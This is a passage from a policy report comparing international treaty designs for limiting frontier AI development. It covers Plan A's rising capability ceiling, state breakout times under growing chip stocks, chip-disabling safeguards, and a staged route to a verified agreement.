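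This design gives up more use of AI than the others, because people could go without more capable general models for decades. It is also intrusive. Inspectors would work inside data centres and interview researchers, and could carry out up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and governments could misuse some of the powers. They also say that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist. Amendments need consensus in the Council, so one government could block a change that would weaken the treaty or one that would make it stricter.

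### Plan A's moving ceiling

Plan A's shared capability ceiling starts to rise in the early 2030s, at the same rate in both countries, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.

*Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons for not keeping the ceiling fixed. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and the series of nuclear treaties that began with START ended in 2026 after a few decades. China's hidden chips might produce an intelligence explosion in a little over ten years. Better chips and algorithms might also let a university's computers train dangerous models, in which case no government could verify an agreement. Plan A therefore treats the breakout time of a hidden project as a deadline for solving the safety problems.

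An overt breakout takes less time as the ceiling rises and the chip stock grows, because less work remains and there is more compute to do it. Forethought compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with buildings of dry tinder. Kokotajlo says that if the two countries were a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only a month away by 2033 because of the extra compute, even before counting their better models. He expects 10 to 100 times as much compute. If the time needed falls with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a tenfold increase would shorten the year to about four months and a hundredfold increase to about five weeks. Kokotajlo's one-month figure therefore requires either the top of his range or faster returns to compute than Gan assumes.

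Plan A proposes destroying the new chips if the deal breaks down. American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and vice versa. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Destroying the new chips would leave both countries with roughly their old stocks of chips, but they would keep their better models and methods. The MIRI draft would require a withdrawing state to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during the notice period, which is meant to have a similar effect.

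Plan A would also shorten the detection delay. Research data centres would publish their activity in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could notice a dangerous project without waiting for a monthly audit.

The weak point is that a government might not use its power to destroy chips, because its rival would probably retaliate and both economies would by then depend heavily on AI. A violator might bet that the other side would accept the violation. Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be huge and thinks it should be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. But this makes the threat much less credible against a moderately dangerous step. In his example, a Chinese company works on AI that learns continually on the job, which breaks many existing safety methods. If China's regulator approved the work, the United States might respond only with tariffs or other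 diplomatic pressure.

Plan A restricts AI use the least. In its scenario the economy roughly doubles each year, though only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Companies would have to reveal nearly all their research, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Phones and home computers would not need monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world, which nobody could organise secretly.

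The two governments would have to agree repeatedly that a higher ceiling was safe. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, and he thinks anyone who fears this enough should support a complete shutdown instead. The AI Futures Project includes a shutdown as an alternative, Plan S, which one of its members says might even be better than Plan A. Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

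### The stages before a full agreement

Governments are unlikely to adopt any of these designs in one step. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical six-stage route, without dates, modelled on how countries have built up earlier arms control agreements. The table shows the estimated time an open run of 10^27 FLOP would take at each stage. Before the agreement takes effect, a state needs no time to reconnect its chips, so the other steps take 30 days instead of 60.

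| Stage | What the governments do | With 1 million H100e | With 5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a joint declaration, start tracking chips, fund research on verification | 59 days | 36 days |
| 2 | Exchange yearly reports on AI systems and data centres, give notice of large training runs | 59 days | 36 days |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test inspection methods | 59 days | 36 days |
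| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | 89 days | 66 days |
| 5 | Work on safety while the agreement holds | 73 days after two years, if methods improve 50% a year | 63 days |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In the first three stages these times aren't strictly breakout times, because the run would break no binding limit. At stage 2 other governments would know about the run in advance, but could only object. At stage 4 the run becomes illegal, so they can respond as soon as they detect it. But they gain only about 30 days, because the MIRI draft leaves the chips in place. At stage 6 the parties are lawfully building what the agreement used to prohibit, so breakout time no longer applies.

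A slow negotiation could cancel that gain. If the first three stages took two years and chip stocks grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, as AI 2027 forecast, a state with a million H100e would have 5 million when the agreement took effect. It would then need 66 days to break out, barely longer than the 59 it would have needed at the start. Each country would also have a reason to buy chips and finish its largest training runs before the limits applied. A temporary freeze at stage 2, when governments begin to disclose their data centres, would prevent much of this.

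Kokotajlo tentatively suggests that even sooner, the United States could pass a law requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers. They now spend perhaps half of it on research and training. He thinks officials could easily check compliance and that the law might slow progress by 25% to 50%. This would give governments more time to negotiate, but it wouldn't lengthen an overt breakout, since a government could redirect the chips serving customers to training.

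None of the stages comes close to the two-to-three-year target proposed on LessWrong. Stage 4 would provide even the one-year minimum only if each country held no more than about 95,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that a single Google data centre in Omaha already runs more than that.
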